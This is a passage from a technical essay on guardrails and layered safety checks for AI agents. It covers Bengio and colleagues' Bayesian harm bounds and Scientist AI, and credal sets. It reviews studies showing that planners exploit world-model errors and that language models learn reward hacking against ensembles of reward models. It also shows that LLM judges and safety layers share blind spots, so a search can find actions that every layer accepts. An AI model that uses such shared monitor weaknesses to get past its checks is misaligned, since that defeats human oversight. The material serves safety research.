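Dividing by $P(\tau^* \mid D)$ gives $h(\tau^*) \le h(\tilde\tau)$. The guardrail can calculate $h(\tilde\tau)$ without knowing which theory is true. But the proposition doesn't specify how many observations are needed for this bound to hold, and the guardrail can't tell from the data when it has enough.

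An AI system's actions influence what it observes next, so its observations are rarely independent. The second bound allows for this. It relies on the fact that if $\tau^*$ is true, the probability that its posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Call the theories it keeps $I_\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

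$$h(\tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I_\alpha} h(\tau)$$

for every action at every time.

The right cut-off $\alpha$ depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If that prior is one in 1,000 and the developer wants 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be below 0.00005. The guardrail then has to consider theories that the evidence makes very unlikely.

The second bound also allows two theories to predict the same data. At the invented water plant, a theory that includes the reaction between acid and hypochlorite predicts the same readings as an otherwise identical theory that omits it, as long as the two chemicals never meet. Ordinary operation never changes the relative weight of the two theories, so a reaction the modellers thought improbable at the start stays improbable.

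### Three theories and a missing reaction

Suppose the plant's guardrail holds three theories about how ozone might escape, with posteriors of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Under the third, running two pumps at once can push ozone into the pump room. A proposed schedule does run two pumps at once, and the theories put the probability of harm at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.6. The average, weighted by the posteriors, is

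$$0.90 \times 0.001 + 0.08 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.6 = 0.0137.$$

A second schedule flushes the line that acid and hypochlorite share. Under all three theories, acid only dilutes the hypochlorite, and the probability of harm is 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004 respectively, but the true probability is 0.9.

| How the guardrail estimates harm | Two pumps at once | Flushing the shared line |
|---|---|---|
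| Weighted average | 0.0137 | 0.0011 |
| Worst case, cut-off 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Worst case, cut-off 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.004 |

With a limit of 0.05, only the worst case with the lower cut-off and the rule from the first bound would block the first schedule. The rule would block it because the third theory has the largest product of posterior and harm. For the second schedule, every method gives a figure far below the limit. Lowering the cut-off to zero still would not block it, since the highest probability of harm under any theory is 0.004.

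As with the earlier set of 100 models, a single theory that includes the reaction can block the flush. If its posterior is 0.01, the average rises only to about 0.010, which still passes. But if the cut-off is below 0.01, the worst case rises to 0.9. Worst-case reasoning therefore helps when somebody has thought of the danger but considers it unlikely.

A false theory can also have a high posterior when the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the theories put the chance of heads at 60% and 40%, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads are ten ahead, the first theory has a posterior of about 98%, although it is false. As the tosses continue, the lead never stops switching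 between the theories, and each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to 100% again and again.

Usually, one wrong theory fits the data better than the rest, and the posterior concentrates on it. But the theory that best fits everyday data may not be the best at predicting harm. At the water plant, accurate flow readings could favour a theory that is completely wrong about the chemistry.

The definition of harm can have the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which the data show whether harm occurred, and another in which the data show whether the equipment recorded it. While the recording works, no observation can distinguish the two theories. If the recording fails, the evidence favours the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. It could then block an AI system's first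 attempt to tamper with the record, provided the correct theory counts tampering as harm.

### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has up to ten visible features, and its average reward is the number of those features that appear on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The machine explodes if a reward exceeds a threshold close to the average reward expected from the best lever, so the levers with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion.

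The software agent begins with all 1,024 possible lists equally likely and updates its beliefs after each pull. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each. They compared the two worst-case rules with a guardrail that uses the weighted average and with one that is given the true list.

The cheating guardrail allowed almost no explosions when the limit on harm per pull was low enough, but many when the limit was 0.1. Small risks accumulate even when the guardrail uses the true theory. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. To keep it below 5%, the limit per pull would have to be about 0.002.

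With the averaging guardrail, the machine never exploded at low limits but often did at higher ones. The rule from the second bound depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near one, the rule rejected few pulls and the machine often exploded. When $\alpha$ was near zero, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it did about as well as averaging, sometimes slightly better or worse. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, which is so close to zero that the guardrail is of little use.

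The rule from the first bound was also very cautious, even though the experiment violated its assumptions of independent data and distinct theories. In a separate test of pulls with a true harm probability of 0.5, the worst-case estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large.

The experiment is a fair demonstration of the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but it does not show that worst-case reasoning beats averaging when both are similarly cautious. It also could not test what happens when the true theory is not among those considered, because the 1,024 theories covered every possible list.

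Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles to using the method outside a simulation. Developers would have to estimate posteriors over far more theories than a computer can enumerate, then search those theories for a cautious one before every action. A neural network that does this will make errors, and the agent proposing the actions may learn to exploit those errors. A complete theory of the world would also be too large to handle, so they hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, which might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything.

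### Sets of probabilities without weights

The credal sets in davidad's plan belong to imprecise probability, an older approach that assigns no weights to the distributions in a set. For the schedule that runs two pumps at once, it would give a range of 0.001 to 0.6 for the probability of harm. A cautious planner then chooses the action whose worst result across the set is best.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, builds a theory of learning on such sets. Each hypothesis is a set of possible environments. It can state a few regularities and leave everything else open, so it does not have to describe the whole world. If $K$ is such a set, $\pi$ a policy and $U$ the payoff, the best result that a policy can guarantee is

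$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in K} E_{\mu}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $E_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$ is the expected payoff of the policy in environment $\mu$. Suppose the real environment belongs to one of the agent's sets. Under suitable conditions, an agent that learns in this way eventually does at least about as well as that set guarantees. In the coin example, the hypothesis "on each toss, the chance of heads is between 40% and 60%" covers the fair coin, although neither of the two exact theories does.

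This improves on requiring one exactly true theory, because a modest claim is easier to get right than a complete description. A sound overapproximation has the same advantage over an exact model. But the learning guarantees normally require that the agent can recover from its mistakes, which is not true of a toxic gas release. The real environment must also belong to one of the sets. If every set is built on the false claim that acid only dilutes hypochlorite, none contains the real plant.

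The modeller could leave open what happens when two untested liquids meet, but the guardrail would then block every schedule that brings such liquids together. If 40 of the plant's 200 schedules do this and only one of the 40 is dangerous, the guardrail blocks 39 harmless schedules until somebody tests the liquids.

Evidence also narrows a set slowly when its theories have no weights. Suppose the guardrail makes ten observations, each half as probable under the third ozone theory as under the other two. The theory's posterior falls from 0.02 to about 0.00002. A set without weights still contains the theory, because the observations were possible under it, so the upper figure remains 0.6. Practical methods therefore often drop theories that explain the data poorly, which brings back a form of weighting and requires choosing a cut-off. Infra-Bayesianism allows a prior over its sets and also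 tracks how probable each member made the observations.

A guardrail that reports a range can treat ignorance differently from known danger. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes three responses to a set-valued estimate of harm: deploy, abstain or defer. A natural rule is to deploy if the whole range is below the limit, abstain if the whole range is above it, and otherwise defer to people. With a limit of 0.05, a guardrail using this rule would refer the two-pump schedule to an operator but approve flushing the shared line, because the three theories give a range of 0.001 to 0.004 for the flush.

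### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and others made the Bayesian guardrail part of a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the long-term plan as training a world model and an inference machine from scratch to approximate the Bayesian posterior. The system could then act as a guardrail for any AI agent, however its developers built it. It might sample theories using generative flow networks, which are trained to produce candidates in proportion to a score. If training succeeds, these networks return many plausible theories instead of only the best one.

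*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed safety argument published by LawZero, the organisation that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. It describes a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. A second component, the Explainer, generates other statements that might be relevant to whether that statement is true, such as possible causes. The Predictor estimates how likely these are, and the system can average its answer over several sampled sets of them.

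The training data distinguish facts from claims. If a manual states that two chemicals are safe to mix, the data record only that the manual states this, and the Predictor has to infer whether the claim is true. In principle this helps with shared errors, because the Predictor could infer that ten manuals copied one mistaken source.

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much compared with withholding it:

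$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate and $H$ is the harm. The system can check an agent's proposed actions in the same way. This guardrail uses a single averaged probability rather than the worst case among plausible theories. Measuring relative increases makes it more sensitive than a fixed limit of 0.05. If the probability of harm is 0.001 when the plant does nothing, the two-pump schedule's average of 0.0137 is an increase of 2.6, which multiplies the odds by about 14. Flushing the shared line gives an increase of only 0.13. A limit of 1 would block the two-pump schedule but allow the flushing.

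Bengio and colleagues still require that the class contain at least one correct causal model and that every model have a positive prior. They defend this by letting models be programs of any length, since programs can express every known scientific model. A class this broad includes a model of the reaction between acid and hypochlorite. But a prior that favours short programs gives long ones extremely little weight. If the true model has a prior of $2^{-100}$, the second bound from 2024 needs an $\alpha$ below about $4 \times 10^{-32}$ for 95% confidence. No practical search could examine every theory above such a cut-off, so the difficulty with a class this broad is finding the true model with limited computation.

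The 2026 argument handles this by assuming that, with more training, the Predictor's answers approach the posterior on nearly all the questions it meets in use. Those questions depend on who asks them. If an AI agent searches for plans that pass the guardrail, the Predictor has to be accurate on the plans the search finds. The safety argument excludes adversarial questions.

### A guarantee about deception

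The main theorem of the 2026 paper addresses a different danger, that training produces a Predictor that systematically understates harm. The theorem groups all possible Predictors by their score on the training objective. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training raises that fraction. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is then at most $C \times R$.

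The paper argues that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together, and that $C$ is modest because training never rewards a Predictor for what its answers cause. It does not measure either quantity. Its example is a hypothetical guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors misjudge any given turn, and the errors are independent, the fraction that misjudge all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$.

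Bengio and colleagues call this figure illustrative and do not assume independence in the theorem. They are right not to, because a neural network gives related answers to related questions, so one false generalisation can affect thousands of them. If one Predictor in 1,000 treats slow, friendly influence as harmless, at least one in 1,000 will misjudge every turn. They can reply that such a Predictor would differ from the posterior on many safety questions and that training penalises this, but that works only if the posterior itself predicts the harm.

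The theorem defines danger relative to the posterior, not to the real world. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes due to missing data or computing power, and states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. A Predictor that had no evidence of the reaction between acid and hypochlorite could satisfy every condition of the theorem and still approve the flush. The result would be useful against deception, but it does not remove modelling error as a shared cause of failure.

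### How varied the sampled explanations are

Averaging over sampled explanations protects against a danger only if some of the samples include it. The slot-machine experiment did not test sampling, because the agent could keep track of all 1,024 theories. Generative flow networks are trained to sample theories in proportion to their posterior probability, so if training succeeded, the samples would vary and would sometimes include unlikely theories. The 2026 paper describes the Explainer more loosely, as a trained component that proposes a small set of statements relevant to a question. The paper reports no measurement of how varied these statements are, so their diversity is an assumption.

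Even perfect sampling can miss a danger. In the ozone example, 20 independent samples have a 67% chance of missing the third theory, which has a posterior of 0.02. The system would then estimate the average probability of harm as about 0.0017 instead of 0.0137. It would need 149 samples to have a 95% chance of including the theory at least once. An Explainer that deliberately looks for causes of harm could find the theory sooner, but somebody would have to check that it does.

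The different explanations also all depend on the same Predictor, which estimates how likely each statement is. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, "not an independent source of truth". If the Predictor is wrong about chemistry, it will be wrong in every sample that depends on chemistry. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, compares the arrangement to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier, and concludes that only the component that estimates probabilities has to be neutral. That is reasonable for misleading arguments, which the Predictor can reject, but less reassuring for omissions, because it cannot reject an argument that nobody made. The Predictor can still estimate the probability of harm directly, but then the sampled explanations add no protection.

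Fornasiere and colleagues write that they are testing each component at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest inspecting the Explainer's samples and checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when a question is paraphrased or translated. These tests could reveal confusion about meaning, but a system that fails to account for a hazard can still answer questions about it consistently.

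A more direct test would compare the sampled theories with an exact posterior in a small world where researchers can calculate one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly measures how far language models' beliefs diverge from an exact Bayesian calculation. Researchers could use the same method to find out how often a sampler misses unlikely but dangerous theories. They would have to list every theory in advance to calculate the exact posterior, so the test could not show whether the sampler would find a danger missing from their list.

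## Learned models and checkers that make the same mistakes

LawZero's safety argument excludes adversarial questions, but an AI system that searches for plans can produce such questions without anyone intending it. The search keeps whichever plans score well, including those that do so only because the world model is wrong about them.

### How search finds modelling errors

Suppose a planner at the invented water plant examines 100,000 dosing schedules, and the world model wrongly predicts that 1 in 10,000 of them is safe. We should then expect about

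$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 10$$

misjudged schedules. The chance that there are none at all is about one in 22,000.

The planner might still choose a harmless schedule. Suppose 1,000 schedules pass every check, of which 990 are harmless and ten are misjudged. A random choice would be a misjudged schedule 1% of the time. But the planner picks the schedule with the best score, and a modelling error can improve a score. For example, flushing a line before the acid has drained saves time, and a model that omits the reaction does not penalize this. If each misjudged schedule is 100 times as likely to have the best score as each harmless one, the planner picks a misjudged schedule about half the time.

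Extra layers do not remove the ten schedules if the verifier evaluates those layers in the same model. A new layer rejects schedules that the model predicts are dangerous, and the model predicts that these ten are harmless. The layer may reject a few of them for an unrelated reason, such as weak disinfection, but it will reject harmless schedules for that reason about as often. A stricter layer can also raise the proportion of misjudged schedules. If the developer tightens the limit on ozone, and this removes 900 of the harmless schedules and none of the ten, misjudged schedules rise from 1% to 10% of those that pass.

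A layer that uses a different world model can do much better. If the second model misses 1% of dangerous schedules, and its misses are independent of the first model's, only 0.1 of the ten would pass both on average. A search ten times as large would raise that average to one.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how search exploits learned world models. Their models predict a compressed version of what a robot's camera would show after a sequence of actions. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, draws new sequences that resemble those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in a simulator to see whether more searching helped.

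On one task the robot had to get through a door between two rooms. Over 148 problems, the share of plans that worked rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even as the predicted distance from the goal kept shrinking throughout. Within the first 30 rounds the planner found working plans for 122 of the problems, but its plan after round 30 failed on 64 of those.

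The effect was large in seven of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Those seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. The tests measured failure to reach a goal, not harm. But the same mechanism matters for safety checks, because in both cases the search selects plans using a prediction that is sometimes wrong.

Tian and colleagues then tried to identify the failing plans from the model's own predictions, using a measure that is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The predicted distance from the goal scored 0.51 on the door task, and the highest result for any other prediction-based score, on any task, was 0.63. The predicted endings of failing plans were usually as close to the training data as real camera images are. A second safety layer that examined the same predictions would have had little information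 for detecting the failures.

The researchers trained a small network to infer the total movement between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner then penalised plans whose actions did not match that movement. This raised success on the door task from 39% to 76%. Correcting the model worked slightly better. Some of the errors came from position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, and a model adjusted on corrected labels reached 82%. The first repair detects plans whose actions are inconsistent with their own predictions. It would not help with the flush at the water plant, where the prediction follows from the valve settings but leaves out the gas.

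Other recent experiments give more mixed evidence about the strength of this effect. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner's predicted return was too high, but by nearly the same amount. The researchers had suspected that a planner that follows the model's gradients would exploit errors more than one that samples plans at random, but they found no evidence that their combined planner did. *Back on Track* (2026) describes a planner that searches only near the actions a robot would normally take, where the model has more data. According to the paper, this planner exploits modelling errors less but still does so. The narrower search also restricts it to familiar solutions.

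A plan can fail because the model is wrong or because the planner did not search long enough. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes how machine translation researchers tell these causes apart by scoring a known good answer with the model. If that answer scores higher than the one the search returned, the search missed it. If it scores lower, more searching would not have helped.

### Ensembles of reward models

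Researchers who train language models met the same problem earlier. They often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its scores to improve a language model. The language model can learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. One possible remedy is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they overrate different answers.

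Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this remedy with unusual control over how much the reward models had in common. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch that differed only in random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they built some five-member ensembles whose members all came from different pretraining runs, and others whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

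The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models that shared a pretraining run with the selecting model also tended to overrate its choices, while models from other runs gave those choices lower scores. Fine-tuning starts from what a model has already learned, so models from the same pretraining run tend to judge unfamiliar answers alike.

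Ensembles therefore worked better when their members had different pretraining. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used reward models of the largest size in the ensemble tests to select the best of several candidates. They then used a still larger reward model to compare the selected summary with one the language model produced without selection.

| Reward models used for selection | Selected summary preferred |
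|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The best ensemble removed about a third of the single model's losses. The larger reward model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a language model judge that was not trained on those data. The ensembles still helped, but the second judge's scores showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first judge's had.

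Some errors appeared in every member of the ensemble, even with different pretraining:

- When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data.
- When they trained for good summaries, the summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original also doubled.
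- When they trained for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that states less has less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data. The members disagree about borderline cases, but training pushes the language model towards extreme answers, where all the members can extend the same mistaken pattern. The researchers also tried using the lowest score in the ensemble, which corresponds to requiring a plan to be safe under every model in a set. This was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores, and it can't correct an error that every member makes.

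### What researchers have learned about ensembles since

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of why shared errors survive. In the simplest case, the error of judge $j$ is a shared part $c$ plus a part $u_j$ of its own, all independent of one another. If $J$ judges give equally variable scores and we average them, the variance of the average's error is

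$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}.$$

If the shared and independent parts of each judge's error both have variance 0.5, one judge's error has variance 1, the average error of five judges has variance 0.6, and the average error of a hundred has variance 0.505. Adding judges reduces only the independent part. Disagreement among the judges also depends only on that part, so a developer who watches for disagreement gets no warning of a shared error.

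No analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that every judge shares. If every judge overrates lists by two points, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were two points better. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact verifier and a judge of a different kind.

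They also calculate what search can do with the remaining error. If a system picks the highest-scoring of $K$ candidates, the expected amount by which the ensemble overrates the winner is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln K},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the average's error if errors are normally distributed, and we ignore any error that is the same for all candidates. With five judges and $v = 0.6$, the bound is 2.4 for 100 candidates and 3.3 for 10,000. If the judges shared no error, $v$ would be 0.1 and the bound for 10,000 candidates would be 1.4.

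The bound grows slowly because very large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. That distribution is a reasonable description of many small misjudgements of quality, but not of the error caused by a missing chemical reaction. A model that omits a reaction is right about nearly every schedule and completely wrong about a few, so the full error appears as soon as the search reaches one of those few.

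*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more favourable result. If a reward model is close to the true reward on average, over the answers the language model gave before training, the improvement from training carries over to the true reward. The paper also derives how quickly averaging several reward models brings the result closer. This agrees with the gains that Eisenstein and colleagues measured, but averaging still can't remove errors that all the reward models share.

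Newer experiments confirm that training can find that error. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on school mathematics using the judgements of several language models instead of the correct answers. Accuracy improved at first, then declined with further training while the ensemble's reward kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. The trained model had learned forms of reasoning that most of the judges accepted even though the solutions were wrong.

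### Measuring shared mistakes across language models

The models in these ensembles were often closely related, and models from different companies might differ more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on three datasets in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Two were public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs of a résumé and a job description. On the leaderboards, they measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

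| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and models with the same architecture did too on the leaderboard where the researchers could check this. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and used different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

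Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree on them more often than random guessing predicts. But the reason for the agreement hardly matters when one model is used to check another. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own and so overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

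Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that also takes account of how confident the models are. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the probability that two models choose the same answer, if each chooses at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Let $c_{\text{exp}}$ be the same probability for two independent models of the same accuracy. The similarity is

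$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The similarity score is zero if the models agree only as often as independent ones would. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions agree on about 65% of them, counting shared wrong answers. If two real models with the same accuracy agree on 80%, their similarity is about 0.42.

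The researchers had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions. The judges did not see the correct answers. Each model also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which gave an objective measure of accuracy and similarity. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another and also deserve higher scores. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. One judge marked 71% of the answers from a smaller model of its own family as correct and 67% of those from a rival, although the rival was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

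Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and the researchers did not establish what does. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues predate the strongest current models and rely largely on multiple-choice questions, so neither gives a figure that a developer could use for a safety check today. But both found the same trend, which is evidence against expecting better models to be more independent checkers.

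Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on data labeled by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two models' mistakes were less similar before this training.

### The correlation between two checks

For two safety layers, the figure that matters is how often both miss the same dangerous output. A common way to express this overlap is the correlation $\varphi$ (phi). If two checks miss dangerous outputs with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and both miss with probability $p_{12}$, then

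$$\varphi = \frac{p_{12} - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}}.$$

It is zero if the misses are independent. Suppose each check misses 10% of dangerous outputs and $\varphi$ is 0.5. The joint miss rate is then

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.055,$$

or 5.5%, where independence would give 1%. Adding the second check has not quite halved the misses.

A small $\varphi$ can be misleading in two ways. First, $\varphi$ can't reach 1 if the checks miss at different rates. If one check misses 1% of dangerous outputs and another misses 10%, the highest possible value is about 0.30. At that value, the less reliable check misses everything the better one misses, so it adds nothing. Second, when misses are rare, even a slight correlation can account for most of the joint misses. If two checks each miss one dangerous output in 1,000 and $\varphi$ is only 0.05, they miss together about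 51 times as often as independent checks would.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured $\varphi$ for checks on the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One of the five layers was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three of them from one company.

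The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If these misses were independent, the two layers together would have missed 1.4%, and they actually missed 1.3%. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2%. This corresponds to a $\varphi$ of about 0.43, close to the worked example.

Yang also converts each result into a number of equivalent layers. This is how many independent layers, each with a miss rate equal to the geometric mean $g$ of the individual miss rates, would produce the observed joint miss rate $p_{\text{joint}}$. The number is $\ln p_{\text{joint}} / \ln g$. The two checks in the worked example are equivalent to $\ln 0.055 / \ln 0.1$, or about 1.26 layers. An action that a layer refers to a person counts as missed in the table below, but as caught in the percentages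 above.

| Layers combined | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 |

The last figure is uncertain because there were only two actions that all five layers missed, but the comparison between pairs is more reliable. The median $\varphi$ was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.014 for the rules paired with a judge. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later added a judge from a third company, and its misses overlapped with those of the other four about as much as theirs overlapped with one another.

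A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. The original rules caught many dangerous actions that groups of three judges missed. Yang then added a set of rules for cloud services, and the extended rules missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions. Every group of three judges had caught all of the newly caught actions, so the added rules made those groups no safer.

The results do not establish that rules and judges fail independently, because they fell short of the standard of evidence Yang had set in advance. The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of examples. Their developers had tuned them on one and added missing rules after seeing cases from another. The rules missed about 6% on those two collections and 53% on the third. In a further test with another team's examples, every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, and the misses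 of the rules and a judge were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Nobody in the main study was trying to get past the checks. A system that searches for actions every layer accepts could get past them more often than these averages suggest.

Yang could not determine why the judges fail together. Some actions may be hard for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the judges may share a weakness of their own. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the excess, depending on how Yang estimated it.

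According to Ghanem, two checkers can share training data, a common ancestor model, a training procedure or company, the surrounding software, a method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying a model from another company changes some of these but usually not the training data, which may be why Yang found so little benefit. Using hand-written rules also changes the method of checking. But if the written standard is wrong, any check that applies it correctly will pass the error, whatever method it uses.

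### Failure modes that alignment techniques share

The techniques used to make AI systems behave well can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai assess seven such techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model on a weaker model's labels share almost all their weaknesses. For instance, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to hide its aims. All seven techniques except Scientist AI could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its training.

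The authors based the table on judgement rather than measurement, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. The table marks iterated amplification as free of the risks of deception and of collusion between AI systems, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. We also cannot infer from a shared weakness how often two techniques would fail together, just as Knight and Leveson's programs could share a fault yet rarely fail on the same input. The table is best used as a list of overlaps to measure.

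### What carries over to explicit world models

The argument about search carries over almost entirely, because it requires only that the model misjudges some plans and that the planner selects plans by the model's predictions. It therefore applies to hand-written equations as well as to neural networks. The experiments by Tian and colleagues support it directly, at least for learned models of simple simulated tasks. An explicit model has the advantage that people can read it. Once somebody finds a missing reaction and adds it, the correction applies to every plan and every layer.

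The figures for judges and reward models are weaker evidence. Their assessments of each case vary for many small reasons, so two judges that share a misconception may still disagree about a particular action. But correct proofs that rely on the same modelling error all miss the same danger. A $\varphi$ of 0.43 between two judges therefore probably understates the overlap between two layers that use the same part of one world model. It is little guide to the overlap between layers that use different parts, such as the chemistry and the wiring.

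The judges are a closer parallel to separately built world models, particularly if AI systems build them. ARIA's original plan had advanced AI models help write the world model, and language models that learned chemistry from much the same texts might well leave out the same reactions. The programs that language models wrote for the 1986 anti-missile specification also suggest this, since many contained the same geometric mistake. But none of these studies compared the omissions in independently written world models, and answering a multiple-choice question differs from deciding what a world model needs to include.

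Borrowing the judges' figure at least gives an idea of what is at stake. Suppose two world models each miss 1% of dangerous schedules, and $\varphi$ is 0.4. When the first model misses a schedule, the second misses it too with probability

$$0.01 + 0.4 \times 0.99 \approx 0.41.$$

About four of the ten misjudged schedules that the planner found at the water plant would pass both models, compared with an expected 0.1 if the models were independent.
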